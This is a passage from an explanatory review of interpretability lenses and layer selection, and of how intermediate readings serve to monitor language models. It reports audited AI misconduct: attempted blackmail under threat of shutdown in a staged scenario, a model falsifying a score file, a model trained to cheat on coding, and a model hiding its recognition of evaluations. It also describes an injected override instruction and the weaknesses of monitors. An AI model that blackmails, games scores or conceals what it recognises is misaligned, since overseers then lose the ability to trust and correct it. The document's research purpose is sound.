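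A ninth test used short written answers instead of labels. T5-Large, an older Google model, answered questions from SQuAD v2.0, a dataset in which some passages contain the answer and others contain only a plausible wrong one. The system fell back on the model's answer without the passage for 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the others. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the system successfully tells good context from bad. The fallback was more common on misleading questions, as it should be, but the system didn't use it on 97% of them. When it did, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time, so the fallback improved the answers to about 2% of all the misleading questions.

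### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average over all prompts, so gains on correct prompts can offset harm on false ones. In our invented example, all 32 spoiled answers came from the 200 false prompts, so the average loss on those prompts is 0.16, more than three times the tolerance, even though the threshold passes. Wynn and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to false prompts taken separately. Setting negative losses to zero is more cautious, but in their tests the loss on false prompts could still exceed the tolerance.

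New prompts also have to resemble the calibration prompts. The method kept working when the researchers varied the share of false prompts from 5% to 90%, but the calibration and test prompts had the same mixture each time. Suppose the share in our example rises from 50% to 90% after calibration. The average loss becomes 0.9 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.10, twice the tolerance. An attacker who writes prompts to exploit the system would violate the assumption even more, and the paper warns that the method offers no strong protection against particular worst-case prompts.

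A trivially safe threshold is also easy to find. If the threshold is so high that no layer reaches it, the system ignores the context every time and the average loss is exactly zero. The guarantee doesn't cover how much of the benefit of good context survives, which is what matters. It also doesn't ensure good answers in absolute terms. If the model does badly without any examples, the system can match that performance and still do badly.

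Wynn and colleagues still had to make some choice about depth. Early layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the researchers barred exits in the first half of the network. A 32-layer model, for example, could exit no earlier than layer 16. They chose the halfway point by experiment and say that other applications may need a different one. This limit is awkward for Llama-2-7B, whose critical layers are 13 to 17, because many of the permitted exits come after the false labels have started to take effect.

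### Choosing a layer without labels

Calibration needs prompts with known answers. Several groups have looked for properties of the hidden states that would identify a good layer without them.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied considerably between datasets and models. They tested several rules for choosing the layer, and most did poorly in at least some cases.

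Their own rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud of points. They estimate it at each layer by comparing the distances from each hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In most of their tests, the dimension peaked once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. They suspect that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text and the second its exact wording. They choose the layer at the first peak, but skip that peak if the dimension climbs steadily above it over the next seven layers.

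The table shows average AUROC on five question-answering datasets for probes at the layers that different rules chose.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Uses labels to choose | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | No | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Lowest curvature from token to token | No | 0.697 | 0.847 |
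| Highest effective rank | No | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Lowest probe loss on validation data | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Most consistent training gradients | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 |

The first-peak rule does best on average, although on Llama it only ties with choosing the layer whose probe has the lowest validation loss. Its lead was clearer on two summarisation datasets. But training the probe requires labelled answers, and anyone who has those can try every layer. In Wang and colleagues' timings, training and checking probes at all of Llama's 32 layers took about 30 seconds per dataset, compared with 10 seconds to calculate the intrinsic dimensions. The rule is therefore more useful for indicating where information about errors tends to be than for avoiding the need for labels.

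Rai and colleagues' method for medical images comes closer to working without labels, because it uses only normal images, both to choose the layers and to build the detector of unusual images. The method gives each normal image a score at every layer, then picks the combination of layers whose average scores have the lowest entropy, meaning that they fall into few bins of a histogram. In an earlier version of this idea, changing the number of bins alone could lower AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points, so Rai and colleagues average the entropy over five bin counts to make the choice more stable.

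Their results show that such a rule can still fail badly. On brain scans, it raised one model's AUROC from 55.2% to 100% for images that differed only slightly from the normal ones. But on tissue slides, it lowered another model's AUROC from 52.7% with the last layer alone to 36.4%, well below guessing. Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, and without labels the user can't tell in advance which result to expect.

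Using some labels helps in choosing layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOES, a method that selects three or four layers using the labels of 20% of the training data. It fits a linear predictor to each layer and picks the best layer, then adds layers that explain what the chosen ones miss. It also favours layers whose hidden states spread evenly in many directions. For one speech model, LOES chose the four earliest layers to detect faked speech and a later group to recognise emotions.

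Batra and colleagues compared LOES with three label-free rules on seven text-classification tasks. With BERT-large, the curvature-based rule was the best of the three, averaging 72.1% accuracy. With ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, it was the worst, at 55.7%, slightly below simply using the last four layers. LOES beat all three rules on average with both models, reaching 73.3% and 64.9%. These models turn text into vectors for a classifier and don't generate answers, so the results may not carry over to models like GPT-J.

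*You Only Pass Once* (2026) found no benefit from combining layers instead of choosing one, in a system that decides whether a language model should answer a question or abstain. A weighting of five layers, learned from labels, scored 0.835, 0.890 and 0.952 AUROC on models of three sizes, while a single fixed layer scored 0.836, 0.891 and 0.952.

These rules select a layer that is informative across a whole dataset. None of them are designed to detect a misleading prompt, and a layer can be informative about film reviews but still give wrong answers when the labels in the prompt are swapped.

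### Fixing the depth in advance

The simplest alternative is to choose a depth before looking at any results. *U-Space* uses a model's hidden states to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. It reads them two-thirds of the way through every model, at layer 40 of 60 in Gemma 4, 42 of 64 in Qwen3.5 and 27 of 40 in Magistral. It uses this depth because earlier work found that the Jacobian lens works best after the first third of the layers and before the last few.

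A depth fixed like this isn't chosen by comparing results across layers, so a lucky choice can't inflate its result. The method still did better on average than the eleven established uncertainty estimators the paper tested, with an AUROC of 71.1% against 69.6% for the next best. But when the paper tried every layer, the hidden-state part of the method's score varied a lot with depth and worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Two-thirds is a sensible default for estimating uncertainty, though each model may have better layers. For reading an answer under false demonstrations, the two-thirds depth would be close to the chosen exit layer in about half of Halawi and colleagues' models and far from it in several others.

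A more tailored option is to measure the right depth once for each model and reuse it across tasks. Some evidence supports this, since GPT-J's critical layers and the decision layers of the Qwen and Mistral models stayed at the same depth on almost all the datasets tested. If these layers hardly move, the task may matter less than the examples from medical images and speech suggest.

This is a good reason to think the problem is manageable for one model and one family of tasks, but it doesn't show which layer to read. The best layer to read may come before or after the critical layer, depending on how much useful computation the later layers still do. A decision layer isn't a better guide, because the answer that settles there may be wrong, and the experiments that found stable decision layers used no false demonstrations.

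The evidence for stability also comes from a narrow set of tests, in which the model answers with a single label or letter. Even on the film-review task, Halawi and colleagues found no accurate intermediate layer to exit from with some wordings of the prompt. An operator would therefore have to repeat the measurement on the prompts they receive. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) takes this approach, setting the exit depth for each deployment from the questions users ask there. Its criteria include whether an early token matches the token the full model would have produced. That makes sense for saving computation, but on a misleading prompt it would count every error that exiting early corrects as a mismatch.

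Even if the best layer to read is the same for every task, the operator still needs to know how often the examples are false. At layer 16 of GPT-J, the estimated break-even share is 13% either way. A company that writes and checks its own examples is probably well below that share and should use the whole model. A service that accepts examples from strangers might be above it, but would have to check a sample of its prompts to find out.

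## Using intermediate readings to monitor a model

Someone who only wants to know whether something has gone wrong inside a model can compare the whole sequence of readings across layers with the sequences that normal prompts produce, instead of picking one layer.

### Detecting prompt injection

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether intermediate readings could detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets. For the attacked version, they added an instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to read the model's predictions for the answer options at every layer, and fitted an outlier detector to the readings from normal prompts only. Because the detector needs no examples of attacks, it might also catch unanticipated kinds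 of attack.

Detecting the attack from the sequence of readings across all layers worked almost perfectly on five of the nine datasets. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at a single middle layer, matched or beat it on most of them, so reading every layer brought little extra benefit. The sequence keeps only a few numbers from each layer, while one hidden state has thousands.

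Pettyjohn and colleagues used their OmniLens method to repeat the experiment on three other models, and added a tenth dataset. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing. The last column is calculated from the averages they report for the five easy datasets and for all ten.

| Model | Lens | Five easy datasets | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.693 |
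| GPT-2 | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.671 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3-8B | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3-70B | Logit lens | 0.999 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3-70B | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.781 |

On the easy datasets, the logit lens did as well as the trained lens. The logit lens had done much worse in the original experiment, but Pettyjohn and colleagues think that gap was specific to Pythia. Every lens was weak at detection on datasets that test knowledge, such as school science questions, possibly because the answer options differ from question to question, so even normal readings vary a lot. On these datasets, the trained lens did better than the logit lens in the largest model (0.80 against 0.68 on one set of science questions) but worse on average in the 8-billion-parameter model.

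Every attack used the same sentence, which a simple text search would also catch. The median success rate across datasets, counting cases where the answer changed to the planted one, was 93% for the 8B model and 100% for the 70B model. The detectors used the final output along with the intermediate readings, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the middle layers revealed attacks that couldn't be detected from the output alone.

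### Finding a behaviour and changing it

A monitor that detects a problem may also help locate where to fix it. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested this on toxic language. They counted the toxic words among the top lens readings at different components, then subtracted a direction associated with such words at the components with the highest counts.

In Llama-3-8B, the MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but changing them reduced toxic text the most. The MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, and changing them made the text more toxic. Across the six component types, the correlation between how much toxicity the lens showed and how well the intervention worked was −0.43. With so few types, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 40% of the time, so these results don't establish that interventions work worse where the lens shows more toxicity. They do show that the place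 where toxicity is most visible can be a bad place to intervene. In the 70B model, the toxic signal was spread thinly over many attention heads, and removing the heads that the lens flagged worked no better than removing random ones.

A lens did help to choose a layer in another experiment, which used questions that need two facts. The researchers wrote each question in two forms, one naming the intermediate fact and one leaving it out. At a chosen layer, they added the difference between the two forms' hidden states to the hidden state of the second form. When they made this addition deliberately strong, the layer the lens selected gave 61% of the greatest possible gain in the 8B model, compared with 34% for the last layer. Even the best layer raised the average probability of the right answer only from 1.3% to 8.3%.

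### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens both turn a hidden state into a prediction of the next token. That isn't ideal for monitoring, since a model might use the idea of blackmail long before it writes the word, or without ever writing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write at any later point.

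Suppose we change one token's hidden state very slightly at layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state of that token and, through attention, of the tokens after it. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to the change, and the Jacobian is the matrix that relates the two. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many cases:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

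Here $t$ is the position of the changed token, and $t'$ covers that position and all later ones. The average also runs over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then use the model's own last steps:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Estimating the matrix takes some computation but no training. In the paper's tests, averaging over as few as ten passages gave better readings than the other two lenses.

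Averaging over later positions brings in words that the model isn't about to output, while averaging over passages removes effects that depend on one particular context. For example, the model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 200 of the 1,000 passages, and raises the score of "8" by 0.5 in the two passages that mention legs. The averages are 0.1 for "spider" and 0.001 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider". The label shows what the direction makes the model more likely to output in general, which can be quite different from what the model outputs next.

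### What the Jacobian lens shows at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, the top words tend to name abstract concepts, and the same word often stays at the top over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readings predict the next token instead.

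One prompt told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The arithmetic never appeared in the output, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word it was writing.

The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, since those layers are furthest from the output. To check, the researchers ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth onward, it was close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So the model itself changes at that depth, though the early layers might still contain concepts that the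 lens can't read.

The Jacobian lens also recovered more of the intermediate steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six of the paper's sets of test prompts, though only slightly more than the logit lens on two of them. On the two-step questions, removing its direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. But at most layers, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

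A Jacobian-lens reading that differs from the output therefore doesn't indicate a problem. "Spider" is a step towards "8", so the two don't contradict each other. This makes the lens a poor tool for measuring overthinking, because that measurement requires two answers to the same question.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging a direction's effect over contexts can hide effects that depend on context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so "yes" won't appear in the reading, even though the direction may determine the answer in every context.

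False demonstrations raise the same problem for the Jacobian lens as for the tuned lens. The lens uses a Jacobian averaged over ordinary text, so it might give "negative" for a gloomy review even when demonstrations with swapped labels lead the model to answer "positive". There seems to be no published test of the Jacobian lens on such prompts.

The Jacobian also describes only very small changes. If a later component is already fully active, a small change to the representation may not affect it, even though removing the whole representation would. This is a reason to check the lens with larger interventions. Using the same matrix for quite different contexts might also give poor results.

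The lens can show only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that someone has to connect. The reading is also just a list of words, so if it contains "user", "fake" and "report", we can't tell whether the user faked the report, the model is about to fake one, or the text is about fake reports in general.

### Swapping one concept for another

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says an active pattern in a model means that "the word is on its mind". The evidence for something like this comes mainly from experiments that changed the patterns.

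In the question about webs, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with an "ant" component, and the answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that later layers used the concept to work out the answer. If the "spider" pattern had only contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

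The same kind of swap can show that a reading is irrelevant to a task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its answer to a question about a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

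A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the readings. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the text with line breaks in about the right places, so it must have used the line length, yet numbers were almost absent from the readings. They appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised processing can bypass the representations that their lens reads, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do so too. Finding nothing suspicious in the readings therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe.

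### Audits of Claude models

In one safety experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant in a staged scenario and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 (7%) when the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

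Removing these directions may also have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and the missing words could have changed the rest of its reasoning. But in 29% of the original runs, or about 52, the model didn't mention a test and still never attempted blackmail. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. So the missing words probably don't explain the whole effect, although the original runs without them may have differed in other ways. Even with the directions removed, the model refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

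A training experiment had a better control. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked to pause partway through a task, then tested it without asking for reflections. In some tests, the model acted as an agent that had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so the increase wasn't just due to general damage from the removal.

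Other audits relied on readings alone. During a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false numbers. An investigator could use this as a lead, but the edit itself was visible in this case, so the reading mainly adds a hint about how the model represented what it was doing.

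The researchers also tested a model that earlier work had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the intermediate readings at the start of its responses included words like "fake" and "secretly", which almost never appeared in a normal model's readings. But these words were already common after the first stage of training, when the model had only read documents describing such cheating, and their signal grew stronger after the model practiced cheating. A reading of "secretly" could therefore partly reflect the subject of the training documents rather than an intention to deceive.

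### A test on a model trained to hide that it recognises evaluations

It is hard to check a monitor meant to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, because nobody knows which prompts the model has recognised. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to provide this information. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response when it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then used the sign as the label for testing three kinds of monitor.

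How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the prompt said about the model's situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of responses by default and 94% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the prompt said that it wasn't one, the sign appeared less than 1% of the time on every dataset in that test.

The researchers built all the monitors on the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the sign, and applied them to the trained model's hidden states from before it produced the sign. The monitors were linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, measured just before the model began reasoning. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two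 sets were designed to study whether models recognize evaluations.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Even these figures overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the best of 10 probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens and 18 ways of scoring the oracles after seeing the results. A Jacobian-lens score taken from Anthropic's work had a median of only 0.531. The BBH results are also weak evidence, because whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

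The test may be unfair to the monitors. The trained model produced the sign mostly on exam-like questions, including in over 99% of its responses to two multiple-choice benchmarks. The sign was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had written that someone might be testing its behaviour. A monitor that looks for words like "fictional" suits a staged blackmail scenario better than a multiple-choice question. It may have missed the sign because the monitor and the sign measure different kinds of recognition.

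One probe direction was better for changing the behaviour than for detecting it. Its median AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, but adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. In Lee and colleagues' gambling experiments, a readout predicted the bets but didn't control them. A direction that works for one task may therefore not work for the other.

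### Probes and lenses in practice

Companies have begun using such tools on their own models. Donnelly and colleagues took one of their probe directions from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, and Pettyjohn and colleagues cite work on probes for production use in Gemini, Google's family of models. Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens can show a concept nobody thought to look for.

Gurnee and colleagues based their Jacobian-lens score for evaluation awareness on a range of layers rather than a single one. They averaged the readings for "fictional" and "simulation" over the layers from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, then subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words. They compared this score with a different tool that turns hidden states into written descriptions. In audits of Opus 4.6, that tool flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The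 Jacobian-lens score separated these positions from the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

That would be hard to use as an alarm. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that catches 80% of the 198 positions would also flag about 26% of the rest. An overseer would get about 158 correct alerts and more than 24,000 false ones. The other tool may be wrong, so the true figures could be better or worse.

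False alerts matter less when a person or another AI system investigates a few transcripts. In one test, an automated investigator judged 18 claims about six transcripts using Jacobian-lens readings from a single layer, 71% of the way through Opus 4.6. It did about as well as an investigator with written descriptions on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, the model answered an English message in Russian. The written descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, but the early Jacobian-lens readings contained no Russian-related words. The written descriptions had an advantage in this comparison because the correct answers also came from them.

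### When a middle layer and the output disagree

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, readings from the middle layers seemed to conflict with the output. The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then started its response with the option it had rejected. "BUT" was prominent in the readings, far more so than when they started the response with the preferred option. In 88% of cases, the model nevertheless went on to argue for the option it had rejected. An overseer could reasonably infer that the model's state registered a conflict that didn't appear in the text. To conclude that the model still held its first preference, the overseer would also need to change the "BUT" representation and see whether the argument changed.

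In a classification task, an overseer might treat any disagreement between a middle layer and the output as a warning that the prompt contains false demonstrations. The usefulness of this warning depends on how often the two also disagree on prompts without false demonstrations. Suppose 5% of prompts contain false demonstrations, and the layers disagree on 60% of those and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 prompts, 30 with false demonstrations and 95 without would trigger warnings, so 24% of warnings would be correct. That may be accurate enough for sending prompts to review, but replacing the output with the middle-layer answer would make many correct answers wrong.

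To find out what the disagreement says about the model's decision, someone has to change the middle-layer representation. In the invented film-review example, the correct label "negative" leads by 1.2 at layer 16, and later layers turn this into a lead of 1.0 for "positive". We could reverse the part of the hidden state that represents the review's sentiment, so that "positive" leads by 1.2 at layer 16 instead, and let the model finish. There are three main possibilities:

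- If the later layers simply outweigh an earlier preference for "negative", the answer should stay "positive" and its lead should grow, to about 3.4 if the later contributions don't change.
- If the later layers use the sentiment to apply the prompt's swapped labels, the answer should change to "negative".
- If the later layers don't use this part of the hidden state, the answer and its lead should hardly change.

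Only the first result would support the idea that the model favoured the correct label and then overrode it. In the second case, the model uses the correct sentiment to produce the wrong label. The third result could also mean that other parts of the model supply the same information, so the test is worth repeating with several layers or tokens changed at once.

The researcher would need to make the usual comparison with random changes and also run the test with correct demonstrations, where reversing the sentiment should reverse the answer. No published experiment seems to have done all this with false demonstrations.
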